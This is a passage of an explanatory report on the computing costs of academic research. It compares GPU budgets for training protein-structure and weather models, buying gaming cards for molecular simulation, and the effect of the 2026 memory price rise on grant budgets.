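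The rebuilt models went further than the original in some ways. Only about 58 per cent of AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed a set of checks for physical errors, such as overlapping atoms. Wohlwend and colleagues added a correction to Boltz-1 that raised its pass rate to 97 per cent. Boltz-2 also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, more than 1,000 times faster than the best simulations, but these predictions are not consistently dependable. When they were compared with eight of Recursion's own sets of laboratory measurements, the correlation exceeded 0.55 in only three.

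Models for designing new proteins can take much less computing power to train. *Emyx* (2026) took three and a half days to train on eight H200s (H100s with more memory), about a quarter of the GPU-hours needed for RFdiffusion3, an established design model. The table shows these models on the scale used in the previous sections.

| Model | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs of the same type |
|---|---|---|
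| *Emyx* | 680 (H200) | One week |
| RFdiffusion3 | 2,700 (H200) | Four weeks |
| Boltz-1 (rough estimate) | 20,000 (H100) | Seven months |
| Boltz-2 (rough estimate) | 33,000 (H100) | Eleven months |
| OpenFold | 50,000 (A100) | Seventeen months |
| OpenFold3-preview2 | 86,000 (H100) | Two and a half years |

### Cheaper ways in

Most biologists need protein structures and have no reason to train a model. The free AlphaFold database holds more than 214 million predictions. For other structures, the AlphaFold website runs 30 AlphaFold 3 predictions a day for free, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. Users lose no accuracy by using the site, but they can't use it commercially and can choose from only a limited set of small molecules.

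ColabFold makes AlphaFold 2 cheaper to run. Before each prediction, AlphaFold 2 searches huge databases for related sequences, which takes a lot of disk space and processor time. ColabFold sends this search to a shared server with faster software. The prediction itself can run on the user's own GPU or on Google Colaboratory, a website that lends out GPUs. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* gives a limit of about 1,000 amino acids on Colaboratory and describes the loss of accuracy as minimal.

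DeepMind's own tests show that a smaller database search risks making AlphaFold 2 less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Leaving out one of two large databases lowered its average score by 0.4 or 0.7 points out of 100, depending on which was left out, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

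A laboratory can also run everything itself on one GPU. For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's guide *Installation and Running Your First Prediction* lists up to a terabyte of disk space, at least 64 GB of RAM and an NVIDIA card from 2020 or later. An 80 GB card can handle 5,120 tokens, where a token is usually one amino acid, one DNA or RNA unit, or one atom of a small molecule. OpenFold3 needs more GPU memory. In tests by the chip maker AMD, its limit was 3,000 tokens on an 80 GB H100 and 5,000 on AMD's own 192 GB card.

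Some ways of saving computing time barely reduce accuracy. AlphaFold 2 originally repeated much of its calculation with different samples of the alignment. Leaving out the repeats makes it eight times faster, with equal or nearly equal accuracy. OpenFold runs three to five times faster than AlphaFold 2 on most proteins and can use the same parameters. It also handles proteins of more than 4,000 amino acids on a 40 GB A100, while AlphaFold 2 crashes beyond 2,500 on the same GPU. The database search needs no GPU, so a group that rents GPUs by the hour can save money by doing the search elsewhere first.

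Research on prediction methods needs more computing power. *SF-Cluster* (2026) looks for alternative protein shapes by running AlphaFold 2 on many selections of related sequences. It took about 17,000 model runs on a server with eight A100s. Even for short proteins of up to 162 amino acids, each job used 12 to 25 GB of GPU memory.

Fine-tuning can make a general model better at one kind of protein. In a contest to predict how drug candidates bind to two coronavirus proteins, entrants received 770 extra structures for training. The top six entries were fine-tuned versions of Boltz-1 or AlphaFold 3. Boltz-2 later did at least as well without fine-tuning, so a group with little computing time might do better to wait for the next free model. Memory is also a problem. The Supercomputing System AI Lab's *MegaFold* project found that a single GPU could train an AlphaFold 3-type model on only about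 380 tokens at a time.

Protein language models are much easier to train because they use sequences alone. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each amino acid. At a third of its rated speed, an A100 could train a model with 35 million parameters on about 40 billion amino acids in a day, for around $120 at the rental price above. This is probably optimistic, since small models tend to use a GPU less efficiently. Such a model doesn't predict a structure by itself, and it would capture less about proteins than one with billions of parameters. Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned the existing ESM2 model of that size in only 35 minutes, so training from scratch makes sense mainly for a group that wants to change the data or the design.

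Language models save the most time when there are many proteins to check. *SpatialPPIv2* uses one to predict whether two proteins bind, and takes half a second per pair. On the same machine, AlphaFold 2 took 96 minutes and AlphaFold 3 about a quarter of that. At these speeds, checking every protein pair in *Mycoplasma genitalium* would take about 16 hours with SpatialPPIv2 and about five years with AlphaFold 3. The result is a list of likely partners that doesn't show how they fit together. A biologist can then run AlphaFold on only the most promising pairs.

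### What one workstation can do

A workstation with a single 48 GB card is enough for most everyday predictions. At the speed DeepMind measured on an old V100, the workstation could run all five AlphaFold 2 models on about 260 medium-sized proteins a day, not counting the database search. It can fine-tune a protein language model with 3 billion parameters in about a week. DeepMind has checked AlphaFold 3's numerical accuracy only on the A100 and H100, so a group with another card should first repeat a few predictions with known answers.

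Training a structure model on a single GPU can take years. One A100 would need two months to bring OpenFold to 90 per cent of its final accuracy, and almost six years to finish training it. OpenFold3-preview2 would take nearly ten years on one H100. The later stages of AlphaFold 3's training also use pieces of 640 and 768 tokens, well above the 380 that fit on a single GPU without better software. A design model the size of *Emyx* would take about four weeks to train on one H200, and longer on a workstation card.

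Predicting how antibodies bind can be too much for one workstation, even without any training. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that these predictions kept improving as the number of random starting points rose from the usual 5 to 1,000, which is 200 times the work. If a prediction normally takes ten minutes, one with 1,000 starting points takes about 33 hours. A group could run one antibody over a weekend, but a hundred would take the same machine about four and a half months.

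## Climate science: weather models trained on a small budget

Weather services make forecasts by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and using the equations of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move through it. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has the leading system, which takes about an hour on a supercomputer to produce its main ten-day forecast. A machine-learning model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over the next few hours. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

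Most of these models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. Companies built the first models that could compete with ECMWF's forecasts, using dozens or hundreds of processors. University groups have since come close to those models with a few GPUs, at first by using a coarser grid.

### Two A100s against 192 V100s

Google's GraphCast forecasts weather on a grid of just over a million points, spaced 0.25° apart (about 28 km at the equator). It predicts 227 numbers at each point, mostly temperature, wind and humidity at 37 heights. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022). The model beat ECMWF's main forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time.

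Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses the same grid but only 69 variables. It consists of four models, which forecast 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report in *Pangu-Weather* that training each model took about 15 days on 192 V100 GPUs. They stopped when they reached the limit of their budget, although accuracy was still improving.

ArchesWeather comes mainly from Inria, the French national institute for computer science. *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid with points 1.5° apart, which gives 29,040 points with 82 variables at each. One snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 2.4 million numbers, compared with 236 million for GraphCast. The main version took 2.5 days to train on two A100 GPUs, although it has more than twice as many parameters as GraphCast.

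The table compares errors in one-day forecasts, measured on the 1.5° grid. The height error is for the level where air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up. Variations in the height of this level show the large-scale weather pattern.

| Model | Processors | Days | GPU- or TPU-hours | Grid | Height error (m) | Temperature error near the ground (°C) | Wind error near the ground (m/s) |
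|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather, 24-hour model | 192 V100s | 15 | 69,000 | 0.25° | 4.5 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4s | 28 | 21,500 | 0.25° | 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| ArchesWeather | 2 A100s | 2.5 | 120 | 1.5° | 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average of four ArchesWeather models | 2 A100s | 10 | 480 | 1.5° | 4.3 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ECMWF's main forecast | None for training | – | – | 0.1° | 4.3 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

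A single ArchesWeather model performs about as well as Pangu-Weather, slightly better on temperature and worse on wind. Averaging four models closes most of the gap to GraphCast. Even after adjusting for the faster A100 chips used to train them, the four together took about an eightieth of the computing used for one Pangu-Weather model. One of the paper's tables lists twice the computing assumed here for a single ArchesWeather model, but the training time and the total for the four models both match the lower figure.

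Averages have an advantage in this kind of test. If four forecasts put a storm in four slightly different places, their average is a blurred storm, which usually has a smaller squared error than a sharp storm in the wrong place. ECMWF's physical model doesn't blur its forecasts, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Lam and colleagues checked for this by blurring both GraphCast's and ECMWF's forecasts by the best amount for each. GraphCast was still more accurate on 88 per cent of the combinations.

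### What the Inria team gave up

The main loss is detail. A cell of the 1.5° grid is about 170 km wide at the equator, so Couairon and colleagues consider their models less suitable for tracking cyclones or regional forecasting. ArchesWeather also can't show how the weather changes during the day, because it forecasts in 24-hour steps, while GraphCast uses six-hour steps.

The team kept 13 heights, the same number as Pangu-Weather, but changed how the model combines information from them. In each layer of Pangu-Weather, only neighbouring heights interact, because air masses mainly affect their surroundings over short periods. Couairon and colleagues let all the heights above a point interact at once. With this change, a 16-layer model was more accurate than a 32-layer model without it and used half as much computation.

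Removing the vertical structure made the forecasts worse. A version that treated the atmosphere as a flat image had about ten times as many parameters, but its average error was 8 per cent above ECMWF's, while ArchesWeather's was slightly below. The team also made a small change unrelated to weather, replacing a formula inside each layer with one that is standard in language models. This improved the main model's average score by nearly six percentage points, about as much as the new vertical design did.

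Other groups have built more physics into their models. *Learning to Advect* (2026) describes a design based on how wind carries air from place to place. The paper reports training the model on the 0.25° grid with 16 H100s for about 0.35 GPU-years (3,100 GPU-hours). That is a seventh of GraphCast's total in chip-hours, but still much more than ArchesWeather needed.

### Ensembles

Forecasters usually want an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of weather that could follow from today's conditions. Each forecast in the set, called a member, has to be realistic and sharp. Couairon and colleagues built ArchesWeatherGen to produce such ensembles. They first trained four ArchesWeather models to predict the average outcome, then trained a smaller model to generate plausible differences from that average. Training the four models took most of the 23 A100-days used in total. The smaller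 model starts from random noise and refines it in 25 passes, so a 15-day forecast takes about a minute per member on an A100.

The usual comparison is GenCast, which *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presents as better and faster than ECMWF's ensemble. ArchesWeatherGen took about a twentieth as much computing to train as GenCast. For the first three days, it was less accurate than even a 1° version of GenCast. After four days it was slightly better than that version, and by days nine and ten it matched the full 0.25° model. A coarse grid therefore reduces accuracy mainly in the first few days. These are average scores, and fine detail may still matter for extreme weather.

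Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) used an even simpler method for *U-Cast* at the University of California, San Diego. They trained a standard image-processing network, which needs fewer than 300 lines of code, mostly to make single forecasts. They used only the last 15 per cent of the computing to train it on ensembles, with two members per example. NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 generated 16 members at every step and took 78 hours on 1,024 H100s, or about 80,000 GPU-hours, before fine-tuning. U-Cast produces odd patterns near the poles, its members are a little too similar, and its forecasts become unstable after about 20 days. These faults don't show in its average score.

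Choi and Hong, at Seoul National University, have now trained a 0.25° weather model on a university budget. Their model, Astra, took 56 hours to train on one server with eight H200s (*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, 2026). In Astra, each region of the globe exchanges information with a few chosen regions, near or far, instead of all of them. Astra matched GenCast's average score and forecast tropical cyclone tracks about as well. Five days ahead, its average track error was 146 km smaller than that of ECMWF's ensemble.

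The table's CRPS score penalises an ensemble for missing the actual weather and for being too confident or too vague. Only the GenCast and Astra averages cover the same variables and days. The ArchesWeatherGen row shows its total converted to two GPUs.

| Model | Processors | Days | GPU- or TPU-hours | Grid | Average improvement on ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | About 160 TPUs for each of four models | 3 each | 47,000 | 0.25° | – |
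| GenCast | 32 TPUs | 5 | 3,800 | 0.25° | 7.1% |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 2 A100s | 12 | 550 | 1.5° | 5.3% |
| U-Cast, set of four | 4 H200s | 3 | 280 | 1.5° | 5.0% |
| Astra | 8 H200s | 2.3 | 450 | 0.25° | 7.1% |

Choi and Hong also point out that the savings at 1.5° came from using a coarser grid. Per grid point, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast took more computing power to train than GenCast. Astra is the first model in the table to reduce training compute without making the grid coarser, but it predicts only 75 variables, a third as many as GraphCast.

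WeatherNext 2 is Google's successor to these models. Google claims in *WeatherNext 2* that the model beats the previous version on 99.9 per cent of combinations of variable and forecast time. Rühling Cachay and colleagues put its training at 490 TPU-days for each of four models. A university group doesn't have to repeat that training, because Google has published the code and trained parameters, including a smaller 1° version. Starting from a trained single-forecast model can save a lot of time; U-Cast's ensemble stage took 1.2 days on one H200.

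Some of the academic groups used GPUs they didn't own. The Inria team used an allocation on a French national machine, which they acknowledge in an earlier version of their paper, *ArchesWeather & ArchesWeatherGen* (2024). Rühling Cachay and colleagues had free credit from the cloud company Modal Labs and time at a US Department of Energy centre. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes an ensemble model trained on a more modest setup of at most two A40 GPUs in a single server.

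The totals also leave out failed attempts and comparisons between designs. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) used more than 430,000 GPU-hours for experiments that trained several types of model at different sizes.

### Storing and moving ERA5

A group with enough GPUs may still lack the storage for the data. ERA5 has hourly maps of hundreds of variables over several decades, and takes up more than 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes), according to Bi and colleagues. No group needs all of it to train a forecasting model, but a useful part can still be very large. The 39 years of hourly data used to train Pangu-Weather contain some 24 million maps, which works out to about 100 terabytes at 32 bits per number.

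Couairon and colleagues needed to download only 1 TB of data for ArchesWeather, and they estimate that the 0.25° version would be 36 times larger. A steady connection of one gigabit per second would transfer 1 TB in a little over two hours and 36 TB in more than three days. The smaller dataset fits on an inexpensive solid-state drive inside the workstation, while the larger one would fit on two large hard disks, which may be too slow.

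Training Pangu-Weather meant reading the training data 100 times in 15 days, or about 7.5 gigabytes (GB) a second across 192 GPUs. Four V100s at the same rate per GPU would need about 0.16 GB a second, close to what one hard disk can deliver. Four H200s would need several times as much, so a group that buys faster GPUs may also have to buy faster storage.

Forecasts also take up storage. Astra can produce a 50-member, 15-day forecast in 34 minutes on an RTX 5090, a gaming card. With every number saved at 32 bits, the forecast would fill more than 900 GB, nearly as much as the whole download for ArchesWeather. The standard test uses 732 starting times from 2020. Running them all on the card would take about 17 days, and saving all the output would require nearly 700 TB. A small group therefore has to calculate its scores as the forecasts run and keep only a few variables.

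Many groups use copies of ERA5 that others have prepared instead of handling the original archive. WeatherBench 2, a public collection of data and tests for weather models, offers ERA5 at several resolutions in a format that programs can read in pieces from the cloud. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* used its 0.25° copy without further preparation, and U-Cast used the 1.5° copy. The Allen Institute for AI has published its trained climate model and the converted ERA5 data used to train it, as *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes.

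A group that uses weather data someone else has already reduced to a coarser grid has to accept that person's choices. Rühling Cachay and colleagues trained a 1° version of U-Cast but couldn't compare it fairly with the 1° GenCast, because Google had made its coarse data by picking out individual grid points, while WeatherBench 2 averages over areas. Couairon and colleagues tried projecting the globe onto the six faces of a cube, which distorts the poles less. They gave up partly because their data had already been reduced on a latitude-longitude grid and didn't convert cleanly.

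### Climate simulations on chips made for machine learning

Conventional climate simulations run for decades or centuries, and many of their calculations need double precision (64-bit numbers). If the deep ocean warms by 0.1°C in a century and the program moves forward half an hour at a time, each step should add about 0.00000006°C. But a temperature near 280 kelvin stored as a 32-bit number can change only in jumps of about 0.00003, so the computer rounds every addition to zero and the simulated ocean never warms. With 64 bits, the jumps are hundreds of millions of times smaller.

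Double precision also takes twice as much memory as single precision. A 0.1° grid with 100 levels has about 650 million points, so a single variable takes up 5 GB at 64 bits. Climate models keep dozens of variables in memory, often for more than one time step, and have to spread this data over several GPUs.

NVIDIA's B300 is rated at only about a thirtieth of the B200's double-precision speed. Climate models spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, so they would probably slow down by less than the ratings suggest.

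One way around this is mixed precision, in which the program uses 64 bits only where rounding would cause significant errors. In the ocean example, it could keep the running temperature in 64 bits and calculate each small change in 32. ECMWF has run most of its operational forecast in single precision since 2021. Weather forecasts are easier to convert than climate simulations because they cover only days or weeks, so rounding errors have less time to build up. Converting a program also means testing it part by part, and a small group may not have a programmer to do that.

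Emulated double precision requires less rewriting of code. The software splits each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the chip's fast low-precision circuits and adds up the results. This works best for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is common in chemistry and materials science. A climate model would probably gain less, because it mostly updates each grid point from its neighbours.

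A group can also train a learned emulator, a machine-learning model that imitates a climate simulation and runs at low precision. *ArchesClimate* (2025) imitates the French IPSL climate model and produces 50 simulated years an hour on one V100 GPU. If one V100 does the work of 200 processor cores, each simulated year takes 4 core-hours, compared with 1,900 for the original. Training took 180 hours on a V100, equivalent to 36,000 core-hours. That is slightly less than two ten-year simulations take with the original model, so training the emulator saves computing time if a group needs at least two more.

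Most of that saving comes from lower resolution, since the emulator produces only monthly values. *ArchesClimate* warns that at the same resolution and complexity, the emulator might need only slightly less computing than the physical model. The emulator still lets a group work on one ordinary GPU instead of waiting for a supercomputer, which is useful where national machines are oversubscribed, as in Australia.

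Weather models can also serve as climate emulators. For *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, the ArchesWeather team retrained its model on a 1° grid. But a model trained only on past weather may do badly in a warmer climate, as Rühling Cachay and colleagues caution about U-Cast. Researchers can train an emulator on simulations of future conditions, but somebody has to run those simulations on a conventional climate model first.

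## Buying: a simulation group and gaming graphics cards

Buying GPUs makes most sense for a group that can keep them busy for years. Molecular simulation groups usually can, because they repeat each simulation from many starting positions. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Kutzner, Páll and colleagues, 2019) says that a typical group's projects keep a medium-sized cluster running non-stop.

Kutzner's team, mostly at the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry in Göttingen, has twice compared computers by how much simulation they produce per euro. Both times, gaming cards gave the best value because they cost a fraction of the price of data-centre GPUs.

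### The most simulation per euro

The team's first comparison, *Best bang for your buck* (2015), covered more than 50 combinations of processors and GPUs from 2014. The researchers ran the simulation program GROMACS on two test cases, a membrane protein with about 82,000 atoms and a ribosome (the cell's protein-making machine) with 2.1 million. They measured speed in nanoseconds of simulated time per day (ns/day). In 2018 they repeated the tests with newer hardware and a newer version of GROMACS.

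The team defined cost as the pre-tax price of a complete computer. They also calculated what electricity and cooling would cost over five years, at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, but left out the time spent maintaining the machines.

| Computer | Price | Membrane protein (ns/day) | Ribosome (ns/day) | Membrane protein, ns/day per €1,000 | Ribosome, ns/day per €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no GPU | €4,400 | 27 | 1.9 | 6 | 0.4 |
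| 2014, two K20X data-centre cards | €10,000 | 55 | 4.0 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 2014, two GTX 980 gaming cards | €5,300 | 62 | 4.7 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 2018, no GPU | €3,500 | 29 | 2.3 | 8 | 0.7 |
| 2018, two V100 data-centre cards | €23,200 | 393 | 27 | 17 | 1.2 |
| 2018, four RTX 2080 gaming cards | €4,390 | 333 | 14 | 76 | 3.2 |

In 2014, two data-centre cards doubled the speed but more than doubled the price, so a group got no more simulation per euro than without GPUs. Two gaming cards were slightly faster and doubled the output per euro. The gap was wider by 2018, when the four RTX 2080 gaming cards produced 4.5 times as much simulation of the membrane protein per euro as the two V100 data-centre cards, and 2.7 times as much of the ribosome.

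The 2018 comparison is somewhat unfair to the V100s, because they sat in an expensive server with two 20-core processors. But the two cards alone cost €16,000, so even if the rest of the server had been free, the gaming machine would have produced three times as much membrane simulation per euro. Counting electricity narrows the gap further, since power and cooling for a gaming machine cost about as much over three to five years as the machine itself.

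Better software explains part of the change between the two studies. At each step, GROMACS adds up the forces between nearby atoms, the electric forces between distant ones and the forces along chemical bonds, and then moves the atoms. The 2014 version sent only the forces between nearby atoms to the GPU. The processor couldn't calculate the rest fast enough, so going from two gaming cards to four made the membrane simulation only 7 per cent faster. The 2018 version could also send the long-range electric forces to the GPU, so four to eight processor cores per card were enough.

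These results apply to groups that need many simulations rather than a single very fast one. In 2018, the team ran at least one separate simulation on each card and added up the output. Speeding up a single simulation costs much more. In the first study, 32 linked computers simulated the membrane protein only 5.5 times as fast as one computer.

### Tests on newer cards

Gaming cards are still good value for this work. *Recent Developments in Amber Biomolecular Simulations* compares the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, with the B200 data-centre chip, using Amber, another simulation program. The B200 was no faster on a system of 23,000 atoms. On a virus with 1.07 million atoms it was about 40 per cent faster (114 ns/day against 82), but it costs many times as much. The computer vendor Exxact, which sells both kinds of card, also considers the B200 and H100 poor value for groups that only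 run simulations (*AMBER molecular dynamics NVIDIA GPU benchmarks*).

A small simulation has too few atoms to keep all of a large chip busy. Much of the price of the most expensive chips also comes from features for machine learning. In March 2024, SabrePC's *Which GPU for MD Simulations* (2024) listed the H100 at $35,000 and the L40S, a plainer data-centre card, at $8,500. On paper, the L40S does nearly twice as much single-precision arithmetic as the H100.

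Results for large systems depend on the program. NHR@FAU (2025), a university computing centre in Erlangen, ran the same virus in Amber at 54 ns/day on an A100 and 31 ns/day on an RTX 3080, a gaming card of the same generation. But Raza and colleagues used NAMD and found almost no difference in speed between an A100 and an RTX 3090 on their 10-million-atom system. So a group should time its own simulations on a borrowed or rented card before it buys four.

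The newest card isn't always the fastest in practice. In the forum thread *Low GROMACS Performance on RTX 5090 Workstation*, a user reports that an RTX 5090 ran a simulation 15 to 20 per cent slower than an older RTX 4080 Super. The RTX 5090 was busy only 25 to 50 per cent of the time. The card was probably not at fault, because the two computers had different versions of GROMACS and the user had seen much higher speeds for the RTX 5090 elsewhere.

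Groups can use the idle time by running several simulations on a card at once. In the first GROMACS study, running five copies of the membrane protein simulation on one GTX 980 gave 47 per cent more total output than running one. *Near-atomistic simulations reveal the molecular principles that control chromatin structure* describes the same approach for DNA packed around proteins.

### What gaming cards lack

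Gaming cards have less memory than data-centre cards, but simulations need very little. The membrane protein used about 50 MB of GPU memory and a system of 12.5 million atoms used 1.2 GB, while an RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

Gaming cards are also slow at double precision. The GTX 780 Ti, one of the fastest gaming cards in the first study, could do at most 210 billion double-precision operations a second, compared with 1,310 billion for the data-centre cards. This hardly affects molecular simulation, which has long relied on single precision, as *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) points out. GROMACS uses double precision only for a few running totals, which it calculates on the processor.

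The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, but this matters little for the same kind of work. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide* (2025) lists a speed of 161 ns/day for a GROMACS test on one H100. A 2026 entry in the guide lists 189 ns/day for two H100s with NVLink, only 17 per cent more, whereas two separate simulations, one on each card, would have produced about 320 ns/day in total.

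Memory errors are a more serious worry. Data-centre cards have error-correcting memory, which detects stray changes to stored bits and can often repair them. Gaming cards have usually lacked it, so an error could spoil a simulation without anybody noticing. Kutzner and colleagues tested the memory of 297 gaming cards for several hours and found errors on eight. The worst card had more than 50 million errors, while others had only a few. The team replaced all eight and recommends repeating the tests from time to time, because makers don't design gaming cards to run non-stop.

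Gaming cards also run hot because makers limit their fans to keep them quiet. In a well-cooled rack, a GTX Titan started slowing down within minutes and lost 7 per cent of its clock speed, with the fan still at 60 per cent. Users can force the fan to run faster, but the computer is then too loud for a shared office. At the time, few vendors would give a warranty for servers packed with gaming cards.

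NVIDIA's licence terms can also restrict where a group runs gaming cards. In late 2017, the company changed the licence for the cards' drivers to forbid use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. It said at the time that it didn't intend to stop researchers working on a smaller scale. A workstation in a laboratory is unlikely to cause trouble, but a university computing centre may refuse to house the machine. Some centres do run gaming cards; NHR@FAU's tests included two types.

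### Machine learning on the same cards

Gaming cards are also good value for machine-learning jobs that fit on one card and don't depend on each other. These include most AlphaFold predictions, training models with up to about a billion parameters, and running a weather model such as Astra.

The advantage of gaming cards shrinks when a model has to be spread over several of them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s* reports one user's test with a compressed language model of 230 billion parameters. One RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, produced 119 tokens a second. Four RTX 5090s produced 121 and drew about four times as much power.

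Pre-training on gaming cards is possible if the model is small. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports that a team trained a language model on a cluster of RTX 5090s for less than $5,090. At the team's estimate of $0.31 per card per hour, $5,090 would pay for about 16,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six months on four cards. NVIDIA limits the card's machine-learning circuits to half speed in one common mode, but the team still found it better value than data-centre GPUs for this job.

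Simulation groups may need more memory in future because some are starting to use machine-learned force fields. These trained models replace the usual formulas for the forces between atoms and can be more accurate. *GRACE-OFF* compares several of them on a box of only 572 water molecules. The largest version of MACE, one of these models, ran out of memory on an RTX 4090 with 24 GB, and in double precision it also failed on cards with 48 GB. The GRACE-OFF models ran on every card, so it makes sense for a group to choose its force field before buying GPUs.

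### A budget for four gaming cards

In 2018, Kutzner and colleagues could put four gaming cards in one desktop computer. This is hard with today's cards because they draw so much power. Exxact's *GPU Workstations & Servers Optimized for GROMACS* lists a four-GPU workstation from $10,374, but that machine holds only two RTX 5090s. A group that wants four 5090s needs two workstations or has to build its own.

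The budget below is for two workstations over five years. It assumes Exxact's starting price excludes GPUs. Card prices are changing quickly, so the $4,000 for each RTX 5090 is also an assumption, about twice its official launch price in January 2025.

| Item | Basis | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Two workstations | Exxact's starting price | $20,700 |
| Four RTX 5090s | $4,000 each (assumed) | $16,000 |
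| Replacements | One card and $1,000 of other parts (assumed) | $5,000 |
| Electricity | 2.9 kilowatts for 80 per cent of the time, at 12.68 cents per kilowatt-hour | $12,900 |
| A student's time | 3 hours a week at $30 an hour (assumed) | $22,500 |
| Total | | $77,100 |

The student's time costs more than the cards. It comes to 750 hours, or more than four months of full-time work, and does not appear on any invoice. A group that already has someone who can manage Linux computers may need less time, but the first few weeks usually take far more than three hours each.

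The electricity figure assumes that each card draws its maximum of 575 watts and that the rest of each computer draws 300. The user on the GROMACS forum saw only 200 to 250 watts per card, so the real bill could be less than half as much. The group still has to plan for the maximum. One workstation could draw 1,450 watts, about as much as an ordinary 15-amp American circuit can safely supply for hours, so the two workstations need separate circuits. The budget does not include cooling.

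At 80 per cent use, the four cards provide about 140,000 GPU-hours in five years, at a total cost of $0.55 per GPU-hour, or $0.30 for the hardware and replacements alone. The $0.30 figure is close to the hourly price in *Puro-2B*, so buying is cheaper than renting only if somebody else pays for the electricity and the student, or if rental prices are higher than in that paper. At 20 per cent use, the hardware and replacements cost $1.19 per GPU-hour.

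If an RTX 5090 runs Amber only as fast as an RTX 4090, the four cards could simulate about 96 microseconds of the million-atom virus's motion a year.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Every computer needs memory chips, and in 2026 their makers couldn't keep up with demand from AI data centres. Liu (2026) reports estimates from the market research firm TrendForce in *最高45%！AI服务器签约后还要涨价*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Contract prices for server memory rose 64 per cent in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise about another 270 per cent in 2026. Together, the two rises would make server memory about six times as expensive in 18 months. The server maker HPE expects high prices to last through 2027.

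Prices have risen most for servers without GPUs. Faisal (2026), in *Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro Are Hiking AI Server Prices*, summarises a *Financial Times* report in which someone familiar with the market said the prices of these servers had at least tripled, while those of GPU servers had risen by at least 20 to 30 per cent. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, specifies that the tripling applies to servers with a lot of memory. The figure is plausible because, if memory made up 40 per cent of a server's price in mid-2025, a sixfold rise in memory prices would by itself triple the total. Memory prices have a smaller effect on the total for GPU servers, since the GPUs account for most of the cost.

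Some suppliers have also raised prices after customers signed. Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro asked for up to 45 per cent more on some orders, sometimes months after the deal, according to ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026), which also cites the *Financial Times*. The best-known case involves XTX Markets, a British trading firm that ordered 1,680 servers from Dell for $549 million. XTX says it paid about $5 million extra to lock in the price, and that Dell then asked for another $62 million to $70 million. XTX has sued in Ireland, and the court has scheduled the case for December.

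A laboratory's order is much smaller, but similar terms can apply. Dell's US sales terms of 13 November 2026 cover public bodies as well as companies. They allow Dell to raise the price or cancel the order any time before shipping if its costs go up, unless the customer has a separate written agreement. HPE introduced a similar rule in February, but in August it went back to guaranteeing the price of confirmed orders under $1 million. A group should ask its university's purchasing office which suppliers have signed a separate agreement, and whether it fixes the price.

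Even without a surcharge, a grant written a year earlier may now be too small. Suppose a group budgeted for the two workstations and four cards above, which now cost $36,700, and prices have risen 25 per cent since it wrote the budget. The grant would include only $29,400 for equipment. The group could buy one workstation with two cards. The remaining $11,000 would pay for the second workstation but not for any cards, so the group would have two GPUs instead of four.

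The group could make up the missing $7,300 from other parts of the grant, if the funder allows it. US federal grants usually charge no overhead on large equipment, so at an overhead rate of 50 per cent, the group would need to cut only about $4,900 of running costs. But that money may have been for a student's summer wages or for publishing the results.

Getting a firm quote in advance doesn't help much, because a grant application can take many months. Dell's quotes normally last 30 days, and HPE's lasted only 14 for part of 2026. Waiting for prices to fall is also risky. In August 2026, Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* reported that many servers with NVIDIA chips would cost over 15 per cent more from early 2027. Gaming cards had also gone up, some by as much as 39 per cent, according to the hardware news site Tom's Hardware.

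Simulation groups can avoid some of these costs because GROMACS needs little memory. Kutzner and colleagues recommend buying the smallest amount of main memory that the vendor offers. A group with an old server can also keep it, memory included, and replace only the GPUs. In 2018, the team replaced the two data-centre cards in a computer from their first study with four RTX 2080s, which raised its speed on the membrane protein from 83 to 410 ns/day. The new cards cost €2,560. The approach still works with later cards. For *Constant pH Simulation with FMM Electrostatics in GROMACS*, Kutzner's group ran an RTX 4090 alongside a processor model from the 2018 tests, in a computer with only 32 GB of main memory. Before ordering, the group should check that the new cards fit in the case and that the old power supply can run them.

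## Renting: the commercial cloud and the overhead charge

A group that can't keep its own GPUs busy may be better off renting them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and smaller specialist companies rent out GPUs. Few academics have the money for this. About 85 per cent of the AI researchers in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no cloud budget.

### How busy an owned GPU has to be

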